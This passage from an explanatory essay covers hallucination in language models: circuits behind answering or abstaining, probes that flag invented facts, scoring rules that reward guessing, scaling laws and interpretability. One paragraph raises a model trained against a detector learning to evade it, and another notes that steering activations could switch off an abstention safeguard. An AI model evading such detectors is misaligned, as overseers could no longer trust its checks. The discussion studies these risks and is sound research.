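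Other models may also reach the decision differently. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that nobody could answer from the information available. A model gives every possible next word a score. The researchers took the highest score of any word that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score of any word that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive result indicates that the model will answer, and the sign matched what the model wrote 97.6% of the time.

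This difference is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could find the components that mattered, which were about 5% of the total in a typical model. Those that pushed the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

In Haiku, by contrast, abstention seems to be the default, and familiarity overrides it. The two accounts may be compatible, because they come from different questions and models, and whole components are much coarser units than features. But it is too early to conclude that language models in general hallucinate through the circuit found in Haiku.

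### Detecting invented names

Researchers can use information inside a model without tracing a circuit. One way is to use a probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from the model's activations. The simplest kind is a logistic regression like the one in the pneumonia project, but applied to activations instead of patients' records.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They used another language model with web search to label the training examples. When they planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling model caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

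On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87. A stronger version, which also made small adjustments to the model, reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, a method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored only 0.71 and needed more computation.

Even the stronger probe catches only about 70% of invented details when it also flags 10% of genuine ones. In a long text with 1,000 details, 100 of them invented, it would flag about 70 invented details and 90 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop a model from answering when the risk looked high. The answers it still gave were more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones, which they judged impractical.

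The probes worked nearly as well on text written by other models, with an AUC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text by the probe's own model. In these tests, the probe's model read the finished text, so the probe could not detect what had gone wrong inside the model that wrote it. It must have relied mainly on how plausible the text was to the model reading it. A probe can therefore be good at detecting false claims without detecting the mechanism that produced them.

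### Training a model on its own signals

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes both to detect false claims and to train Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to withdraw or correct them. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's answers and estimates which are false. The model then keeps, withdraws or corrects each suspect claim. A second pair scores the withdrawals and corrections, and training reinforces those that score highly.

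The researchers report a reduction in hallucinations of 58%, but this is for the trained model together with its probes. For every 100 false claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text affect the rest of the answer | 35 |
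| The model corrects or withdraws false claims | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

The largest part of the reduction comes from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, which seems to make it more cautious. Without the corrections in the text, the reduction was 31%. The original model, with no training, did about as well when it had the probes and the inserted corrections. The full 58% reduction also required generating 32 possible responses to each suspect claim and using the probes to choose one.

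The probes still caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of the claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly withdrew 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

The training had mostly small side effects. Among ten standard tests, the largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The trained model made about 63 factual claims per answer, the same as the original, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. With inserted corrections, it made 59 claims per answer. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text break down.

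A model trained against a detector might learn to fool it. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the grading probes on an unchanged copy of the original model, and they found no sign that the trained model had learned to evade them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside model, supplied labels for the probes and also judged the final results. The researchers checked many of its labels by hand, but a mistake they missed could affect both the probes and the evaluation.

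The probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Using them to grade the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The probes were also much better at choosing good corrections than Gemma was when asked to grade its own, so Gemma's activations evidently contained information missing from its written grades.

### What the mechanism added

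None of these methods repairs the known-name circuit. Goodfire's researchers knew what their probes measured, but they wrote that the mechanisms behind the improvement "remain, as in much of deep learning, elusive". Their result counts against the strong form of the critics' second claim, because they reduced an error without understanding the mechanism that produces it. But 42 of every 100 false claims remained, and 90 remained when the trained model ran without its probes.

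Acting directly on a mechanism has not worked better so far. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately strengthened the components that favour abstaining, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (20%, down from 30%) but declined more answerable ones (42%, up from 32%). Che and Li cite a replication by Vicentino on a Qwen model, in which changing a single feature did not make the model any better at judging when to answer.

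*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a study of a Polish model, warns that a rule based on familiarity makes the model abstain more often when asked about lesser-known people and things. The study also found that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it, so anyone able to change the activations could turn the safeguard off.

Reading the components was more useful than strengthening them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether to answer from the separate contributions of the components in their circuit. They compared it with the models' own choices, with a similar network that read the same number of components from outside the circuit, and with HaMI, a detector that reads a model's activations without looking for a circuit. Averaged over the ten models, the results were:

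| Basis of the decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The model's own choice | 69.2% |
| Components outside the circuit | 69.4% |
| HaMI | 79.2% |
| Components in the circuit | 81.4% |

Finding the right components clearly mattered, since other components gave almost no improvement. But HaMI came within about two percentage points without anyone finding a circuit. Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary refusals, which fell from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. The published averages imply that false answers to unanswerable questions fell only from about 30% to 25%.

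The experiments also left out mistakes like the one about Karpathy. Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions without an available answer, but the Karpathy question has correct answers and Haiku gave a wrong one. A detector of invented names may also miss this mistake, because Karpathy and the ImageNet paper are both real and only the connection between them was false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors are of this kind.

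The explanation is useful in practice even without a repair. It suggests testing models on obscure facts about well-known people, because familiarity with the person may turn off abstention when it shouldn't. A detector's average score would not reveal a weakness on such questions unless the test included enough of them.

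## Why models guess: an explanation from training and scoring

Anthropic's researchers looked for the cause of invented facts inside one model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why language models in general invent facts, without looking inside any of them. First, training a model to imitate text makes some false statements unavoidable, even if everything in the text is true. Second, most tests of finished models give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores have a reason to build models that guess.

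Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, and the fourth works at Georgia Tech. As an example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### Writing is harder than judging

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot. The first part of the argument is about base models.

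Suppose we divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of each. Judging whether a statement is valid should be easier than writing valid statements. To test a model's judgement, we take half of the test statements from the training text, as often as they occur there, and pick the other half at random from the errors. Any base model can act as the judge, because it gives every statement a probability. We count a statement as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

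share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of test statements it misjudges − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the text.

For example, suppose the text gives the birthdays of ten people equally often, so there are 10 valid statements and 3,640 errors. The model has learned five of the birthdays and gives each a probability of 1/10. For each of the other five people, it spreads the probability equally over all 365 dates, so each statement has a probability of 1/3,650, just below the threshold of 1/3,640. The model therefore rejects five of the ten true statements and accepts no errors, so it misjudges a quarter of the test. The bound is 2 × 25%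 − 0.3% − 0, or 49.7%. The real error rate is 49.9%, because the model writes about the five unknown people half the time and is almost always wrong about them.

The proof starts by doubling the share of misjudged statements, which gives the share of the true text that the model rejects plus the share of all errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts a tenth of all errors writes errors at least a tenth of the time. If the rejected truths make up half of the text, a calibrated model must also write rejected statements half of the time. There are only |V| true statements, and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so few of the rejected statements it writes can be true and the rest must be errors.

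The model could avoid errors by writing only the five birthdays it knows. Those birthdays would then make up all of its output but only half of the text, so δ would be 50% and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. Pretraining discourages this, because its measure of error would fall if the model scaled the probabilities of the accepted statements back towards their share of the text. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will tend to do so. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

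### Birthdays that appear once

The bound also helps predict which facts a base model will get wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two ways to label photos of pets. A program can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but not with the pet's birthday, because nothing in the photo is related to the date. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling, like the difference between cats and dogs, follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can reliably give one only if it appeared in the training data.

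How often a base model gets such facts wrong therefore depends on how many of them its training text left out. One can estimate that number by counting the facts that appear in the text exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two little-known people once each, in their obituaries. If we remove one mention at random, the other nine will still include that person unless the mention came from an obituary, which happens in two cases out of ten. So we can expect about 20% of further mentions to be about people the text has not covered. If users ask the base model about people in the same proportions, about 20% of their questions will be about people missing from the text, and its guesses about those people's birthdays will nearly always be wrong.

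Facts seen only once matter because their number indicates how many facts the model has not seen at all. This does not mean that models forget what they have seen only once. The model may have memorized both obituaries perfectly.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of this result, which did not include questions or the answer "I don't know". The version from 2025 includes both. For N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

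error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With ten examples, the third term is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. With a billion examples, a share of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate barely above the share seen once, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

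This is the kind of explanation Steiner wanted from a proof. If we substitute another kind of fact, with a different share that appears only once in the training data, we get a different error rate. The explanation also applies to networks of any design, because the proof doesn't depend on layers, attention or even next-word prediction.

### Tests that reward a guess

A chatbot doesn't have to imitate its training text, so the bound doesn't mean it must make things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered questions from a stored list, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. In the second part of their argument, they address why chatbots don't behave more like this program.

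Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right is then worth 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing, so even an unlikely guess raises the expected score. Of ten popular tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

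Some exams for people deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such a rule to existing AI tests and stating it in each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, an answer is worth on average

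p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is zero when the model's confidence p equals the threshold t, positive when p is higher and negative when it is lower. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer. At t = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, which is how most tests work now.

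Other researchers had penalised wrong answers before, but mostly without telling the model how large the penalty was. No single model can then be best for every penalty, because one that declines to answer often enough for a penalty of 9 declines too often for a penalty of 1. If the question states the penalty, the same model can adapt to both. Kalai and colleagues also want stated penalties in the main tests on which developers compete, such as SWE-bench for programming, because a few extra tests for hallucination would have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing.

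### Fewer wrong answers

OpenAI's post compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Each answer counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). The last three rows of the table show what the models would score under different penalties.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
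| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini is slightly better by the usual measure. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, gave about a third as many wrong answers, and 46% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 24% for o4-mini. It still answered too often under either penalty, because it scored below the 0 that a model would get by never answering.

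The comparison shows how much an accuracy test can miss. It is weaker evidence that better incentives reduce errors, because the two models differ in other ways and OpenAI does not describe how it trained either to abstain. The figures were published before the paper, in a system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), so the theory explains this improvement after the fact.

Later evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of hard questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) cite the argument about guessing as their reason for creating it. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. When the benchmark started in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that runs it, reported that the leading models scored only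 slightly above 0.

The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported an early result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The model therefore answered about 40% of all questions wrongly and rarely abstained. By April 2026 the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded for any model was 17%. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported a rate of 4% for two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, but the drop is too large to be a side effect of that change.

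Greater knowledge can't fully explain the drop, because the hallucination rate excludes the questions that a model answers correctly. It mostly measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. OpenAI had argued that recognising its limits can be easier for a small model, because a model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

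The model with the highest net score still guesses a lot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon is right less often but makes far fewer errors. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) lists it among the models that get at least 45% right, so it answers at most 2.3% of all the questions wrongly. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer (t = 0.9), Claude would score about −29 and Carbon at least 24, although a model told about the higher penalty might answer more cautiously. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

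Artificial Analysis does not say what caused the drop. Incentives have changed at least partly in line with the theory's recommendations. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in the company's main ranking of AI models, so a developer can now move up the ranking by making a model abstain. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's rise partly to fewer hallucinations, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience among the four tests in which Carbon came first. The company also runs a test of legal work in which an answer containing a serious fabrication gets no credit, however good the rest is.

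A cleaner test of incentives would keep the model the same and change only the instructions. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports a result like this from the marketing firm First Page Sage, where a single instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%. The source is not strong, but the size of the effect is plausible. Instructions alone leave most errors in place, as the failed request for Kalai's birthday also suggests.

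A model that abstains more often has not necessarily learned to follow a stated confidence threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on scoring rules in open language models, makes this distinction in its title. If a question sets the threshold at 90%, a model might decline to answer half the time and still be right in only 60% of the answers it gives. To test whether a model follows the threshold, one has to vary it and check whether the model's accuracy on the questions it answers changes too.

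### Looking things up

Developers can also address the first cause, missing facts, by letting a model search the web or a collection of documents before it answers. A birthday that was not in the training text may be in an online obituary. Blake reports that in First Page Sage's study, combining web search with longer reasoning lowered the hallucination rate to 8.6%.

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards an invented one. Sources can also make an answer look better supported than it is. Voss reports that for the three worst services in another First Page Sage study, the citations were wrong more often than the answers.

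Having the right document doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard for simple summaries, where the model is given the full text. Voss gives error rates on it of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for GPT 5.4 as of July 2026.

### Errors that the explanation does not cover

Missing facts cause only some of the errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, although the word contains one. The model processes text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, not individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spells out the word first and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues classify this as a poor-model error, meaning that the model is unsuited to the task or badly fitted to it.

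The general bound also covers poor models. One example is an old type of program that predicted each word from only the two words before it. It should continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". But the program uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it is trained on. Fixing this error requires knowing what information the model uses, because a penalty for wrong answers would only train it not to answer.

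A penalty also works only if a model's confidence is roughly right. Suppose a popular misconception appears so often in the training data that the model is 95% confident in it. At t = 0.75, the expected score for answering, based on that confidence, is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points, so the model will answer and lose 3. Training with the penalty can correct the misconception only if somebody thinks to include the question and knows the right answer.

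Other errors are rare slips on questions that a model nearly always gets right. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every single time. The best model scored 92.4%. A model with a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly still has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 attempts. Scoring rules cannot prevent such mistakes, because the model should answer every time under any reasonable threshold.

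The theory also treats all errors alike. A biography with one false detail counts the same as one that is false throughout, and a wrong birthday counts the same as a wrong drug dose. The sharpest form of the bound assumes that facts follow no pattern, but a person's name and occupation may give some indication of when they were born. The first part of the argument is a theorem about base models, but the second is an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a score, which is almost obvious. They do not prove that post-training makes models guess for this reason, and OpenAI itself writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

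The remaining errors can still do a lot of harm. By June 2026, according to Voss, a public tracker listed 1,598 American court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. That count may have grown because more lawyers use AI and more people check for invented citations, even while the models improved.

### Repair without looking inside

The evidence on hallucination counts against the critics' second claim, that nobody can repair a network's errors before understanding the mechanism that produces them, even though hallucination was supposed to be a prime example. Of the questions that Google's models failed to answer correctly, the share they answered wrongly fell from 88% to 4%. Nobody had to find a circuit to develop the theory or to run the tests that measured this drop. Goodfire's researchers had to read a model's activations to reduce its errors, but changing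 what a test or a training method rewards doesn't require even that.

To fix the guessing, people needed to know that pretraining rewards plausible guesses about facts missing from the training data, and that ordinary tests reward such guesses too. This explanation is causal, since we can use it to predict what would happen if the penalty changed, but it concerns the training rather than the network's parts. Amazon's engineers similarly traced their hiring tool's bias to old CVs. Both cases fit the weaker claim that repair usually requires knowing the cause at some level.

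Abstaining is useful even though gpt-5-thinking-mini got no more questions right than o4-mini. A false statement presented as fact does harm mainly because people act on it, while someone told "I don't know" can look elsewhere. A more serious problem is that a model may decline questions it could have answered. The net score partly accounts for this, because a model misses out on a point for each right answer it withholds.

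A model can abstain at the right moments only if some internal signal distinguishes the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. The known-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are one candidate for this signal. Training can strengthen such a signal and lead the model to use it even if nobody knows where it is. Similarly, a small network learned through training to add using waves before Nanda and colleagues found them.

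Examining a model's internals is more useful for finding out which errors remain. The theory predicts that a model will be unreliable on rare facts that follow no pattern, but it doesn't distinguish a little-known paper by a famous researcher from any other rare fact. The circuit in Haiku indicates that questions about such papers are especially risky.

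## Scaling laws: predicting improvement without explaining it

The critics' third claim is that more scale will not solve the problem. Many developers disagree, largely because of scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's average error from its size, training data or computing power. Researchers found these formulas by fitting curves to experimental results, and developers were using them to plan expensive models before anyone could explain well why they hold.

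### From small models to large ones

The error in a scaling law is usually the loss, which measures how well a base model predicts the next piece of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 1% gives 4.61. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these numbers over a long text, and lower is better.

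Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model had enough data, its loss depended on its number of parameters, N, roughly as

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The arrangement of the layers made little difference. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.949, a cut of about 5%. To halve the loss, N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.076), or roughly 9,000. The loss falls slowly but predictably, so a developer can train a few small models, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a large one before training it.

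Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind published a different formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It includes the number of tokens (chunks of text) in the training data, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 1.690 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the avoidable loss came from having too little data. Training a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same computing power, and its predicted loss is 1.690 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. DeepMind trained this model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

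The two formulas led to different advice. With ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues would have made a model about 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2 times. The formulas also differ on how far loss can fall. The first implies that a developer could halve Gopher's loss by making the model 9,000 times larger and training it on enough data, while the second implies that no amount of size or data would suffice, because half of Gopher's loss of 1.993 is below the formula's minimum of 1.69. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve had to level off somewhere, but they could not tell where from the data they had.

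### One average, many possible errors

Suppose a text has only two words to predict. One model gives each word a probability of 50%. Another gives the first word 100% and the second 25%. Both have an average loss of 0.69, but they will make different mistakes. A scaling law can therefore predict the next model's loss without predicting whether that model will still invent papers by Andrej Karpathy.

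A scaling law also does not indicate what a model with a given loss will be able to do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

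Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of the improvement came from post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Base-model loss doesn't measure these gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point in a reply to Pachocki. The figures below are from an AI-written summary of that reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

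| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores lower on the index, which combines the results of many tests.

### The case for scale

The best-known argument for scale is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a general method that makes better use of computing power outperforms theirs. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who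 had tried to capture how people understand the game.

Sutton's reason is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, while human insight into a subject grows much more slowly. Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them and instead build methods that can discover this complexity. If that is right, developers who wait for an explanation before scaling up will fall behind those who scale up without one.

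The record of 2025 and 2026 supports Sutton. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most but still underestimated progress in mathematics and programming.

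| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

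Todd gives two reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. Todd had also underrated small gains at the bottom of a scale, where going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar trend in software. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. The company concedes that such curves may eventually flatten and that a great researcher's judgement might not come from scaling, but it had not yet seen any ability it could measure depart from its trend.

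This is strong evidence that progress can continue before researchers understand the networks. It is weaker evidence that the models can be trusted, because most of these tests count successes on tasks whose results people can check. A model can solve 94% of a set of mathematics problems and give no warning that its answers to the other 6% are wrong.

### Scale was never alone

Todd had named four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before answering, and software that lets them act as agents. All four kept working, but the formulas from 2020 and 2022 describe only pretraining.

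Some of the strongest evidence against "scale alone" comes from people who made scaling laws famous. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in model capabilities. Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's 2020 co-author and now a colleague at Anthropic, said that outsiders usually overestimate how much computing power the company uses. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), McCandlish put most of the Claude models released that year at under 10²⁶ operations each, including some that were the most capable of their time. That is still up to about 170 times what Chinchilla took, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

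Gains from algorithms and gains from scale are hard to separate, because some algorithms help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Using only part of a network for each word might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who adopts this algorithm and also scales up from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ operations gains a factor of 400,000 in total. If the developer scales up first, the algorithm seems to contribute a factor of 4. If the developer changes the algorithm first, it seems to contribute only 1.1, and the rest seems to come from scale.

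A scaling law also holds only for a fixed training recipe. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the first line would have missed the change. Outsiders can't easily identify the cause because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against computing power, which would help to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

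nostalgebraist's *Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, includes a comment on the faster improvement in AI models that year, when reasoning models arrived. The rate of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI, but Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The comment suggests that both companies may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. That is a guess, but it is simpler than treating the two jumps as separate events.

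The objection is therefore right about how progress happened, but it doesn't help the critics much, because developers rarely found the missing ingredients by working out what happens inside a network. Anthropic describes most progress as "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Sutton's essay is also consistent with this. It recommends search and learning as general methods because both can use more computing power, and reinforcement learning is a form of learning.

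### Larger models that stopped declining

Another objection is that scale can make errors worse. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. The newer models gave more right answers, but they also gave more wrong ones because they attempted questions that earlier models had avoided. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, and the models were not completely reliable even at the easiest level of difficulty.

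Accuracy and errors can rise together when abstentions fall. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and leaves 50 unanswered, while a larger one gets 55 right, gets 40 wrong and leaves 5 unanswered. The larger model gets more questions right, but 42% of its answers are wrong, compared with 40% for the small one. For someone who can't tell which answers are wrong, each answer from the larger model is slightly less reliable.

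The study was a fair warning about the models of its time. But its most capable models were both larger and more heavily trained to follow instructions, so size was not the only possible reason they stopped declining to answer. Results from newer models suggest that training, rather than scale, is the main influence on how often a model abstains. On AA-Omniscience, the test that penalises wrong answers, two of Google's leading models and one tiny model now guess rarely, while the model with the best net score still guesses often.

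The finding about easy questions has held up better. The best models still occasionally fail questions they nearly always answer correctly, and a user can't tell from a lower average loss when that will happen.

### Reading larger networks

Scale might eventually help with explanation too if larger networks organised their knowledge more clearly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people pictures that activated a particular unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should do well compared with guessing, which is right half the time.

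The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from human judges for nine image classifiers. Neither larger networks nor larger sets of training pictures made units easier to understand, and none of the modern networks had more understandable units than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human judges with an automatic measure that agreed well with them, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images better tended to have units that were harder to understand.

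These experiments studied single units in image classifiers, and single units may be the wrong place to look. The features in the partial copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku were easier to label, but researchers needed a lot of computing power to build that copy. A small network isn't necessarily readable either, since the 432-parameter network has not been fully explained. The critics are right on this point so far. Scaling a network improves what training measures, which doesn't include whether people can understand the result.

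### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, machine learning's largest conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. In his acceptance speech, he complained that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists developed working methods for making glass and dyeing cloth, but they also thought they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photos, but not for systems that affect health care or elections.

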